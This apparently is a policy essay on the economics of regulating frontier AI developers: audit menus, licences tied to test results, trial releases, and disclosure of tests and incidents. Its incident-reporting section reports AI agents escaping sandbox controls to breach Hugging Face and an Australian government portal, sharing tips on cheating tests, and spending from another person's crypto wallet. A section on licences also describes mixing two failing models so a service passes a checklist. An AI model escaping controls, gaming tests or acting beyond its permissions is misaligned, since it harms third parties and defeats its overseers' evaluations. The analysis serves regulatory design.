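The menu fails if the careless developer can fake the audit for $15 million, say by tidying its logs and coaching its staff. Because faking is cheaper than the $30 million delay, the developer would pass as careful and release a faulty model immediately. The regulator could shorten the delay from six weeks to just under three, so that it costs slightly less than $15 million, but researchers would then have about half as long to find faults. Alternatively, it could keep the six-week delay and charge a fee for the audit track. With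 a $16 million fee, the careful developer would pay $26 million and still prefer the audit, while faking would cost the careless developer $31 million, $1 million more than the delay.

Both repairs require the regulator to know the costs of honest and faked audits precisely. An honest audit costs only $5 million less than a faked one, so a regulator that misjudges these costs by a few million dollars will set the wrong fee or delay. If faking costs less than $10 million, no fee or delay can separate the two developers as intended.

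### The single-crossing condition

Suppose the audit consists of ten weeks of access, and each week costs the careful developer $1 million and the careless one $6 million. A week of delay costs either of them $5 million. The careful developer would accept up to five weeks of access to avoid a week of delay, but the careless one would accept less than a week. The **single-crossing condition** holds if, starting from any track, the same type is always more willing to make this trade. The name comes from a graph of access against delay, where a curve through tracks that cost the careful developer the same amount crosses any such curve for the careless developer at most once.

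The condition can fail if careless developers can easily tidy up for a short audit but not for a long one. Differences in the cost of delay can also prevent the menu from revealing which developers are careful. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a small, careful developer $5 million because it has few customers waiting, and a careless market leader $100 million. The careful developer then takes the delay and the careless one takes the audit, so their choices reflect the cost of delay rather than how careful they are.

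### What honesty costs the regulator

Economists developed the theory of such menus for monopolies like electricity companies. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator that sets a company's price and subsidy according to the costs the company reports. The rule must ensure that the company doesn't lose money and has no reason to lie about its costs.

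Suppose a unit of electricity costs the company either $40 or $60 to produce. If the regulator sets the price equal to the reported cost, a company with costs of $40 will report $60. If customers buy a million units at that price, it earns an extra $20 million by lying. The regulator therefore has to pay the low-cost company $20 million to report honestly. This payment is an **information rent**, the extra profit that a company gets because the regulator can't tell its type.

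The regulator can reduce the rent by making the lie less attractive. Suppose it sets a price of $70 for a company that reports high costs. Customers then buy only 800,000 units, and the regulator takes the resulting $8 million profit as a tax. A low-cost company that lied would now make $16 million, so the rent falls by $4 million. But when costs are high, customers go without 200,000 units that most of them valued at more than $60, a loss of about $1 million. If both cost levels are equally likely and the regulator cares only about customers and taxpayers, on average it gains $2 million from the lower rent and loses $0.5 million from the lower sales.

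Baron and Myerson also mention a simpler policy, in which the regulator gives the company the entire social gain from its output and lets it choose the price. The company would choose the efficient price because it would receive all the benefits. The policy suits only a regulator that doesn't mind who gets the money.

In the electricity example, the rent goes to the more efficient company, but with AI it can go to the more dangerous one. When faking an audit costs $15 million and the regulator can't charge a fee, the regulator has to reduce the cost of the careless developer's delay from $30 million to $15 million. The $15 million difference is an information rent.

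### Hidden type and hidden effort together

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied a regulator that can observe a company's final costs but can't tell whether high costs come from bad luck or lazy managers.

Suppose a project will cost an efficient company $100 million and an inefficient one $120 million if the managers make no effort to economise. Saving $10 million takes effort that the managers value at $2.5 million, and saving $20 million takes effort worth $10 million to them. The regulator has three options:

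- It could offer everyone a fixed price. It must pay $110 million, or the inefficient company refuses.
- It could reimburse all costs. The managers then make no effort, and if both types are equally likely, the regulator again pays $110 million on average.
- It could offer a choice between a fixed price of $100 million and a payment of $57.5 million plus half of the actual cost. The efficient company does at least as well with the fixed price and saves the full $20 million. The inefficient company would lose $10 million on the fixed price, so it takes the shared-cost contract and saves $10 million. The regulator pays $106.25 million on average.

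The menu beats both single contracts, although the inefficient company makes only half the savings it could. In a later paper, Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe this as a trade-off between getting companies to reveal information and getting them to produce efficiently. They also recall that the best rule for sharing cost overruns is linear, as in the contract that pays half the cost.

Their method needs a measurable result that depends on both type and effort. AI safety has no measure as good as a company's accounts, but near-misses could serve as a partial substitute. The $100 million charge described earlier, for each year with a near-miss, would cost a careful developer $10 million a year on average and a careless one $20 million. A regulator could let developers choose between that charge and a delay that costs $15 million. The careful developer would choose the charge and the careless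 one would choose the delay, provided neither could hide its near-misses.

### Fryer's proposal

In March 2026 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed menus of regulatory tracks for AI developers in the *Wall Street Journal*. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, he argues that regulators often can't observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that developers take advantage of this. He says that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose on merit better than people did, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. This is an anecdote, but one would expect this result when a uniform rule costs good companies more than they gain by continuing.

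*WSJ Opinion*, a reader's summary of the article, illustrates the remedy with two tracks. Track A offers lighter compliance to a developer that gives a certified auditor full access. Track B requires no transparency but imposes strict liability, with penalties that match the harm to society. A risky developer could not pass the audit, so it would choose Track B.

That depends on how much money the developer has. Suppose audit costs and catastrophe risks are the same as before (1% a year with care and 2% without), and Track A carries no strict liability. If each developer has $2 billion in assets, the careful one would expect to pay $20 million a year in damages on Track B, so it picks the audit. The careless one would expect to pay $40 million, so it picks liability. But if each had more than $3 billion, the careless developer would also prefer the audit. So in this example, any careless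 developer that chooses Track B could not pay for a $50 billion catastrophe.

A regulator could require developers on Track B to carry enough insurance to cover the harm. The careless developer would then expect to pay about $1 billion a year, so it would choose to pay $60 million to pass the audit instead. The menu would no longer separate the two types, but both would be audited, which seems better.

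California's SB 813, as introduced, had a similar structure because it offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection is worth most to the riskiest applicants. Complete protection would save a careful developer with $3 billion an expected $30 million a year and a careless one $60 million. If the careless developer could fake its way to a certificate for $15 million, it would gain $45 million, more than the careful one would save. This kind of certification therefore needs an audit that is much harder for careless developers to pass.

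### Objections to menus

The theory can apply even though only a handful of companies build frontier models, since Baron and Myerson's model has just one company. It often assumes that the regulator knows how common each type is. A regulator needs those proportions to find the best menu, but it can find a workable one with much less information. In the first example, it only has to know that the audit costs careful developers less than $30 million and careless ones more. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study monopoly regulation without assuming any probabilities for the company's type, and look for a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances. With so few developers, a regulator could also examine each one closely, which makes menus less necessary.

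A developer's type can also change. A careful developer may lose its best testers to a rival, or train a model unlike any it has built before. Developers could therefore choose a track for each model instead of once for the whole company. But with repeated choices, a developer that expects the regulator to use an earlier choice against it has a reason to hide its type from the start.

Voters may dislike a menu that treats careless developers more leniently than they deserve. Whether the menu is still worth using depends on what share of developers are careless. Suppose faking carefulness costs $15 million, the regulator can't charge fees, and a three-week delay prevents half as much harm as a six-week one. The menu then gains about $35 million for each careless developer and loses $10 million for each careful one. The corresponding figures for delaying everyone six weeks are $70 million and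 $25 million. The menu is better only if fewer than about 30% of developers are careless.

A fee on the audit track would remove this rent, but the regulator may have no power to charge one. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) returns to the electricity problem with a regulator that can neither pay nor charge the company. It gives conditions under which the best rule is a single cap on prices, and finds that it can be best to set the cap so low that high-cost companies leave the market. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) finds that when a company knows more than the regulator about demand, and each extra unit costs less to make than the last, the regulator can gain nothing from the company's knowledge and should set one price. So a uniform rule is sometimes the best one available, even in theory.

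The political objection to a menu is that officials would have to defend lighter rules for one company than for its rival. The usual reply is that every company chooses from the same menu. I think legislators could accept this, since they already tolerate larger differences in how companies are regulated.

The FRONTIER Act's size tiers would give developers no choice of track. Europe's Code of Practice is already close to a menu, because signing it is optional. But refusing to sign isn't clearly worse for careful developers than for careless ones, so regulators can learn little about safety from a developer's choice.

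### Licences as bets on test results

A regulator that designs a menu has to guess what an audit costs each type of developer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) bases the menu on test results instead. The regulator can query a model but can't look inside it. A developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which sets how much it may earn based on how its model performs. A developer that expects poor results expects to lose money, so it stays out.

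Suppose the fee is $15 million, and a developer may earn $100 million if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. Applying is profitable if the chance of passing is above 15%. The regulator therefore needs a test that non-compliant models pass at most 15% of the time and compliant ones pass more often. In a simulation with the same ratio of fee to earnings, Singh and colleagues found that a very strict test left compliant developers with less than a 15% chance of passing, so none of them applied.

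A licence's value can also change with every test. Suppose a model must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests. The licence starts at the value of the fee, and the developer chooses how much of its value to stake on each result. At one possible stake, each refusal raises the licence's value by 30% and each failure cuts it by 70%. If the model refuses exactly 70% of requests, the licence keeps its value on average. If it refuses 90%, the licence gains an average of 20% per test until it reaches a cap, and if it refuses 50%, the licence loses an average of 20%. With enough tests, a compliant developer that chooses a suitable stake can expect to earn more than its fee.

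Singh and colleagues call a market outcome perfect when every non-compliant developer stays out and every compliant one enters. They proved that some set of licences can achieve this if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each test result a model might produce. The set is convex if every random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its boundary.

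A developer can comply with a rule by mixing two models that each fail it. Suppose the rule requires developers to refuse more than 70% of requests about biological weapons and more than 70% of requests about cyberattacks. Model A refuses 95% of the biological requests but only 50% of the cyber ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to A or B with equal probability, its service refuses 72.5% of each kind and complies. Neither model has improved, and an attacker can repeat a request until it reaches the model more likely to answer it.

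In this case, no set of licences can keep out non-compliant developers without also shutting out an honest one. The mixture's expected earnings under any licence are the average of what A and B would earn, so a licence that is profitable for the mixture must be profitable for A or B alone, and a non-compliant developer enters. If the regulator removes every such licence, it also shuts out an honest developer whose single model refuses 72.5% of both kinds of request.

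Each requirement would work by itself. If two models both refuse at most 70% of biological requests, so does any mixture of them. Combining the requirements into a checklist causes the problem, because a developer that fails either one is non-compliant, and the combined set of failures is usually not convex. The same problem affects rules about a model's accuracy on the group it serves worst, but not rules about a single average score, since a mixture can't score higher than the better of its parts.

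The regulator can close the loophole by treating every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. In the example, a developer's two refusal rates would then have to add up to more than 170%. A model that refuses 80% of both kinds of request would be non-compliant, although it meets both original requirements. Alternatively, the regulator could set a threshold for a weighted average of the scores. A threshold of 75% would let that model pass, but also one that refuses every biological request and only 55% of cyber requests.

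Singh and colleagues ran three small experiments:

- In a simulation, a developer mixed three prohibited distributions equally. A regulator that compared the result with each of the three separately granted a licence. A regulator that also prohibited their mixtures did not, and the developer stayed out.
- Two image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds, after training on photographs in which 95% of the water birds appeared against water. One used ordinary training and often relied on the background. The other used a method that reduces this reliance. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second classifier's licence grew to the cap after the regulator had used 300 samples for calibration, while the first never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as water birds on land.
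- In a simulated fairness rule, developers could bet that the gap between their approval rates for two groups was below 0.6. The rule kept out non-compliant developers, but because it used a cautious estimate of the gap, some compliant ones with a gap of 0.5 might also stay out. Those with a gap of 0.45 took part.

None of these experiments involved a frontier model. The theorem also assumes that developers maximise expected profit, but a cautious developer might refuse a bet that would be profitable on average. The theorem covers only rules about how a model behaves, while most duties under SB 53 concern documents and procedures, so being a checklist doesn't by itself make the law's ten-topic framework unenforceable.

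### When the developer does not know either

A menu can reveal only what a developer already knows. *WSJ Opinion* notes that some companies, such as start-ups still learning about their own systems, don't know their type. The same is probably true of a leading developer with an unfamiliar new model.

Guerreiro and colleagues analyse this situation in the May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much harm an algorithm will do. They honestly disagree about it, and the developer is usually more optimistic, but the regulator can't observe by how much.

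Making the developer pay for harm after it happens doesn't prevent releases that the regulator expects to do more harm than good, even if the developer can pay in full. Suppose a release is worth $300 million, the regulator expects $500 million of harm, and the developer expects $100 million. The developer releases the algorithm because it expects to make $200 million after damages, although the regulator expects society to lose $200 million.

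A tax in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, could stop that release, but it would still get the size of a trial wrong. An optimistic developer expects a trial to bring good news, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and wants to include more users. To correct for this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate would be right only for some average developer. This argument applies to taxes of a fixed amount per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax that confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the right trial size would work, but such a tax amounts to regulation.

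The proposed rule has two stages. If the regulator expects the algorithm's benefits to exceed its harm, the developer may release it to everyone immediately. Otherwise, the developer may release it only to a limited number of users. The regulator then looks at the results and either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

The limit balances what a larger trial might teach against the harm it might do. In the model, the best number of trial users is

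μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

where N is the population, κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative trial, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the chance of learning something rises with the number of users. Λ is the expected future benefit of the information divided by the immediate net cost of adding a user. Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5, and the regulator puts Λ at 0.01. The best trial has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of being informative. A developer that puts Λ at 0.02 would want a million users.

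The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's figure. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, because it is no more pessimistic and bears less of the harm, so each one runs its trial up to the limit. The rule therefore doesn't separate optimists from pessimists. The trial produces information that nobody had before, and Guerreiro and colleagues stress that it isn't a screening device.

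This conclusion is more favourable to regulation than the one in the 2023 version, where Guerreiro and colleagues recommended combining a compulsory trial with liability. But the 2026 model begins with an algorithm that already exists, so its two-stage rule doesn't address the incentive to build one that is too risky. The model also evaluates outcomes using the regulator's beliefs, and a regulator that is too pessimistic would block useful algorithms.

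Regulators already use similar trials outside AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting companies test financial products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. In AI, Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a trial of the kind they have in mind. Anthropic chose the limit itself, whereas under the two-stage rule the regulator would choose it and decide what happened next.

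The second stage is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the algorithm. When a release is irreversible, the best rule in the model is to allow algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. This rule would apply to any developer that publishes its model's weights, even if it meant to share them with only a few thousand people.

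## Disclosure of test results and reporting of incidents

A regulator learns from a safety test or a trial only if the developer passes on the result. According to a well-known argument in economics, the law doesn't need to require this, because developers with good results will publish them to win customers, and everyone can then guess that the others are hiding bad ones.

### The unravelling argument

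The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument separately in 1981. Suppose five developers have each tested a model. If customers saw the results, they would pay $100 million for the safest model and $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million for the others. A developer can withhold its results but can't fake them. If all five stay silent, customers pay the average, $60 million, for each model. Then:

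1. The developers with the $100 million and $80 million models gain by publishing their results.
2. Customers work out that the remaining three models are worth $40 million on average, so the developer with the $60 million model publishes too.
3. The average falls to $30 million, so the developer with the $40 million model publishes.
4. Only the $20 million model is left, and customers know what it is worth without seeing its results.

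If customers take a developer's silence as a sign of bad results, every developer except the worst will disclose. Economists call this **unravelling**. It depends on several conditions, none of which frontier AI fits well. Customers must know that each developer has results and draw the right conclusion when one doesn't publish them. Developers must be unable to lie, and disclosure must cost nothing.

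### Silence from developers that may not have tested

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that a company can gain by withholding bad results when outsiders can't be sure it has any results to disclose. Suppose each of the five developers has only a 50% chance of having tested its model, and customers can't tell which ones have. A silent developer may now simply not have tested, and an untested model is worth $60 million on average. If the developers that found their models to be worth $20 million and $40 million stay silent, customers will pay about $51 million for a silent developer's model. Those two developers therefore do better by staying silent, while the developer with a $60 million result still publishes.

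A developer that hasn't tested its model would like to prove that it has no results to hide, but ignorance is hard to prove. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that private auditors can't certify a company's ignorance, although a state may be able to establish it with subpoenas and testimony under oath. In AI, outsiders are usually unsure about a particular test. They may know that a developer tested its model for biological risks, but not whether it also tested a version retrained to answer more fully and got unfavorable results.

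### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If unravelling worked, senders would show every number except perhaps 1.

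Instead, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Suppose senders withhold only 1s and 2s, equally often. The right guess after silence is then 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5, a sender with a 2 gains by staying silent, so the unravelling stops before it reaches the low numbers. Senders withheld low numbers knowingly, because their beliefs about how receivers would guess were accurate on average.

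In experiments by Jin and colleagues, players who did not get repeated feedback were not suspicious enough when others withheld information. People who follow AI get very little such feedback, since they seldom learn what a silent developer found. A VoxEU column about these experiments recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. A regulator could do this cheaply by publishing a list of standard tests and naming the developers that have not released results for each.

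Transparency scores also suggest that developers lose little by withholding information. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions, which may explain part of the fall, and many questions cover topics, such as training data, that reveal little about safety effort. Still, if customers were penalizing developers for withholding information, one would expect the scores to rise.

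### False results and costly disclosure

If developers can lie about test results, customers learn nothing from what they disclose. Suppose a model is worth $80 million with a good test result and $20 million with a bad one. A developer would then gain $60 million by faking a good result, and a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to catch it. Unravelling therefore requires verifiable evidence. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a company could publish its test results and have a reputable independent body attest to them.

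Disclosure can also cost a developer money, for instance by giving rivals a useful detail about how it trained its model. Suppose publishing costs each of the original five developers $15 million. Those with the $100 million, $80 million and $60 million models still publish. The developer with the $40 million model stays silent, because publishing would gain it only $10 million over the $30 million average for silent developers.

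Unravelling is more plausible for a model's reliability than for its catastrophic risks. It starts because customers pay more for a safer product, but customers like the travel agencies in Tsoy's example will pay hardly anything extra for reassurance about biological weapons. They may understand what a developer's silence implies and buy the model anyway. Investors, employees and regulators may care more, but they don't set the price.

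### When compulsory disclosure reduces testing

If developers still don't disclose their test results, the obvious remedy is to require them to publish whatever they find, but a developer may then prefer not to run the tests.

Suppose an untested model is worth $50 million. A test is equally likely to give a good result, which makes the model worth $80 million once customers know it, or a bad one, which makes it worth $20 million. If the developer must publish either result, a tested model is worth $50 million on average, the same as an untested one, so the developer will pay nothing for a test. If the developer is allowed to hide a bad result and customers still pay $50 million for the model, testing brings in $80 million half the time and $50 million the other half. The average is $65 million, which is $15 million more than without testing.

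That gain can shrink if customers suspect that this developer has tested its model, perhaps because an employee mentioned it. They might then pay only $30 million when the developer discloses nothing, which reduces its gain from testing to $5 million. If they are certain that it tested, they pay $20 million and the gain is zero.

When customers can't tell who has tested, their wariness instead increases the gain from testing, because they pay less for every silent developer's model, including the untested ones. If half of all developers test, a silent developer's model is worth $40 million. Both hiding a bad result and not testing become less profitable, and the gain from testing rises to $20 million.

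| Rule and customers' beliefs | Value if untested | Value after a bad result | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is compulsory | $50 million | $20 million | zero |
| Disclosure is voluntary, and customers ignore silence | $50 million | $50 million | $15 million |
| Disclosure is voluntary, and customers suspect that this developer tested | $50 million | $30 million | $5 million |
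| Disclosure is voluntary, and customers suspect every silent developer | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |

Polinsky and Shavell model a case where customers suspect every silent company and each company has its own cost of testing. If those costs are spread evenly between zero and $40 million, the half of developers that can test for less than $20 million do so. A quarter of all developers get a good result and publish it. Under compulsory disclosure, none would test, and customers would learn nothing.

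Mandatory disclosure does less damage in the original model than in this example, because a company that learns how harmful its product is can adjust the price, so the information has some value even if the company must share it. But Polinsky and Shavell prove that companies always value information more when disclosure is voluntary. The advantages of mandatory disclosure are that customers see the bad results and no longer think worse than they should of companies that never tested. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

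They also found that the choice between the rules doesn't matter under strict liability, because customers who will receive full compensation don't need to know the risk. That reasoning fails for a developer with $3 billion that could do $50 billion of harm, because it couldn't compensate everyone in full.

The case for compulsory disclosure seems stronger for catastrophic risks than in the general model. In that model, voluntary disclosure helps because customers hear more good news and buy more of the safer products. With biological weapons, the bad news is much more valuable, because a regulator could act on it before anyone dies. The model also leaves out some of developers' reasons to test, such as finding faults in time to fix them. But compulsory disclosure could discourage testing, especially when tests are expensive and likely to give an embarrassing result.

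### Requiring the tests as well

A regulator could make developers run the tests and publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell write that compulsory disclosure would be the right policy if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. They doubt it can and give two examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test whether the brakes stop a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

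Testing an AI model is harder to specify than testing a brake, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, a thorough test detects 90% of the dangerous ones, a hurried test detects 30%, and neither raises false alarms. Suppose also that the law requires developers to run a test and publish the result, but customers can't see how thorough the test was.

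If customers believe the test was thorough, they pay about $75 million for a model with a clean result. A developer that tests thoroughly gets a clean result 55% of the time and receives $50 million on average. A developer that hurries the test gets a clean result 85% of the time and receives $66 million on average. Hurrying the test therefore gains the developer $16 million, before counting what it saves on the test.

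Customers' scepticism doesn't solve this. If they realise that everyone hurries, they will pay only $55 million after a clean result, which brings a hurried developer back to $50 million on average. But a developer that tested thoroughly would now expect just $39 million, because it would find danger more often and customers wouldn't pay more for its clean results. A rule can help by making developers publish the staff hours, computing time and methods behind each result. Some effort would still be hidden, such as whether the testers followed up a strange answer.

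### When a company will report its own accident

Incident reports raise a similar question, because the company usually learns of an accident first. A company that cares only about money will report if the cost of reporting is below the penalty it expects for concealment. Suppose a company that conceals an incident has a 30% chance of being caught and would then pay $50 million. Concealment costs it $15 million on average, so a regulator can charge up to $15 million for a reported incident and still receive the report. If the penalty is $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for a violation, the regulator can charge only $0.3 million.

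Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that such a scheme can improve on one in which the state has to find every violation itself. If the charge for reporting equals the expected penalty for concealment, a company expects to pay $15 million for an incident either way, so it has the same reason to prevent one. But the regulator does not have to search for incidents that companies report, and companies face a certain charge instead of an uncertain penalty. Arun Malik pointed out in a 1993 paper on pollution that although the regulator can audit less often, it has to impose penalties more often, which may also be costly.

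These limits weaken the $100 million near-miss charge from the discussion of liability. If hiding a near-miss has an expected cost of $15 million, the developer will not report it when the charge for reporting is higher. Care lowers the yearly chance of a near-miss by ten percentage points, so a $15 million charge makes care worth only $1.5 million a year to the developer. With a 30% chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment would have to be at least $333 million for the developer to report near-misses and pay the full $100 million charge.

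Reputation can matter more than any of these fines. Let r be the charge for reporting, F the fine for concealment and p the chance of discovery. Let R be the damage to the developer's reputation if it reports, and S the damage if someone exposes a concealed incident. The developer reports when

r + R ≤ p × (F + S)

Suppose a developer caught concealing information would pay a $1 million fine and suffer $100 million of damage to its reputation. With a 30% chance of discovery, concealment costs $30.3 million on average. The developer therefore reports if a public report would do $20 million of damage, even though the fine is small, but conceals the information if a report would do $40 million of damage.

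### Evidence from factories and workplaces

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that find violations themselves, report them promptly and fix them. It waives the punitive part of the fine but can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies mostly used the policy to report minor violations, such as missing paperwork, while inspectors found more serious ones. Reduced fines may not be enough to get companies to report their most serious violations.

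Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. This is consistent with companies reporting when they think discovery is likely. In a later study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported themselves then improved their environmental performance. But the companies that reported themselves may have already been improving, so the self-reporting policy may have caused little of the improvement.

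Publicity can deter companies too. From 2009, the American workplace-safety regulator issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and below the cutoff. After a press release, nearby employers in the same industry committed fewer violations and had fewer injuries. The regulator would have needed about 210 more inspections to get the same improvement without the press release.

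There is strong evidence that companies fear publicity, but it comes from violations that government inspectors found. If a developer's own report triggered a press release, the same fear would encourage the developer to stay silent. The effect of publicity may also depend on workers being able to change employers or press for changes, which AI researchers can do more easily than the people a frontier model might harm.

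### OpenAI's late reports

Recent incidents involving AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) show how reporting works when it is mostly voluntary. OpenAI describes the most serious one in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach the same month.

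OpenAI did not initially disclose that its AI agents had been using a little-visited German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. According to SiliconANGLE, visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing it the next day. OpenAI confirmed the episode in September, after Reuters had reported it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that two members of Congress had asked the company after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*).

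The delay was just as long when an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that the government gave to parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into the portal while researching medical spending, and retrieved non-public data.
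- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at the agency that runs the portal first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI told the government that it spent the time between discovering the incident and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The agent had not seen any patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

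During the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for about 54 days, then knew for another 29 but did not tell the agency. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, could shorten only the second period. It also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, just as compulsory disclosure can discourage testing. OpenAI found the breach by searching its records, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. A law could address this by requiring developers to monitor their agents, or by running the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

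American law probably did not require anyone to report these events. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover them. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

On 16 September, OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such cases regularly and published six more. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when the company discovered them. By then, it had known about one for 38 days and at least two others for 114. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most had happened in May or June. In one, a model in testing found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it on 26 June, but OpenAI did not discover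 this until September.

OpenAI therefore reported much more after journalists and outside researchers began finding incidents themselves. This fits the theory, since each outside discovery makes further concealment look riskier. But the company had begun searching its records after the July breach, so it had more to report, and the public evidence can't separate the two explanations. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

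The 19 cases are weak evidence of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure, but senior safety staff decide whether to investigate it. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and to findings that challenge its assumptions. This is a sensible way to choose cases for researchers to study, but a regulator that wants to know whether misbehaviour is becoming more common also needs to know how many routine cases there were and how many runs OpenAI searched.

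Counting public incidents can make an open developer look worse than a secretive one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 24 agent incidents from public sources for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from documents that Anthropic had published with its models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Judging developers by these counts would penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

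Better records would make it easier to compare reports and prove concealment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Without logs, an investigator may be unable to determine whether an agent ignored a block or never encountered it.

### Safe harbours and confidential reports

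A **safe harbour** is a promise of a lower penalty, or none, for a developer that meets certain conditions, such as reporting an incident quickly and fixing the cause. A full safe harbour for near-misses would bring in reports even when the penalty for concealment is small, but the regulator would give up the near-miss charge and the incentive it gives developers to take care. With concealment penalties as low as California's, the regulator would lose almost no deterrence by doing this.

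American aviation uses a safe harbour of this kind. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator then generally waives penalties for accidental violations. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, compared with many thousands of pilots, so readers could often guess which company had sent an anonymous report. Even so, two companies contributed incidents to METR's collection on condition of anonymity.

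Confidential reports damage a developer's reputation less than public ones. In the earlier example, a public report would cost the developer $40 million in lost reputation, so it preferred to conceal the incident, at an expected cost of $30.3 million. It would report the incident if a confidential report cost it only $5 million.

Confidentiality can also protect the incentive to test. Suppose a developer must send bad test results to the regulator but not to its customers, who still pay $50 million for its model. Testing then gains the developer $15 million, as it did under voluntary disclosure, and the regulator learns the truth. But if the regulator responds to every bad result with a delay that costs the developer $30 million, a bad result again leaves the developer with only $20 million, and it gains nothing by testing. A regulator that wants developers to test must therefore either respond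 to at least some bad results more gently than it would like or make the tests compulsory.

If an incident report stays secret, customers and investors can't react to it, other developers can't fix the same fault, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator acted on it. The people affected also need to hear quickly. Australia's portal had a security hole that an AI agent had already used, and the agency could have closed it months earlier if it had been told sooner. A reasonable compromise is to tell the regulator and the people affected immediately, then publish a fuller account once the developer has fixed the fault.

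### Models used inside the company

Outsiders know least about models that developers use only for their own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on models that do sensitive work, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. A fault in such a model could damage its successors. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and Europe's Code of Practice requires a description of how the developer uses each model, but neither specifies what to include.

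The proposed disclosures cover what the models can do, what the developer uses them for, how it guards against misbehaviour and who is in charge. Several would give a regulator fairly direct evidence of safety effort:

- how long the models usually work without a person steering them, whether seconds, minutes, hours or days
- what share of the changes to the system that trains new models a human expert reviews
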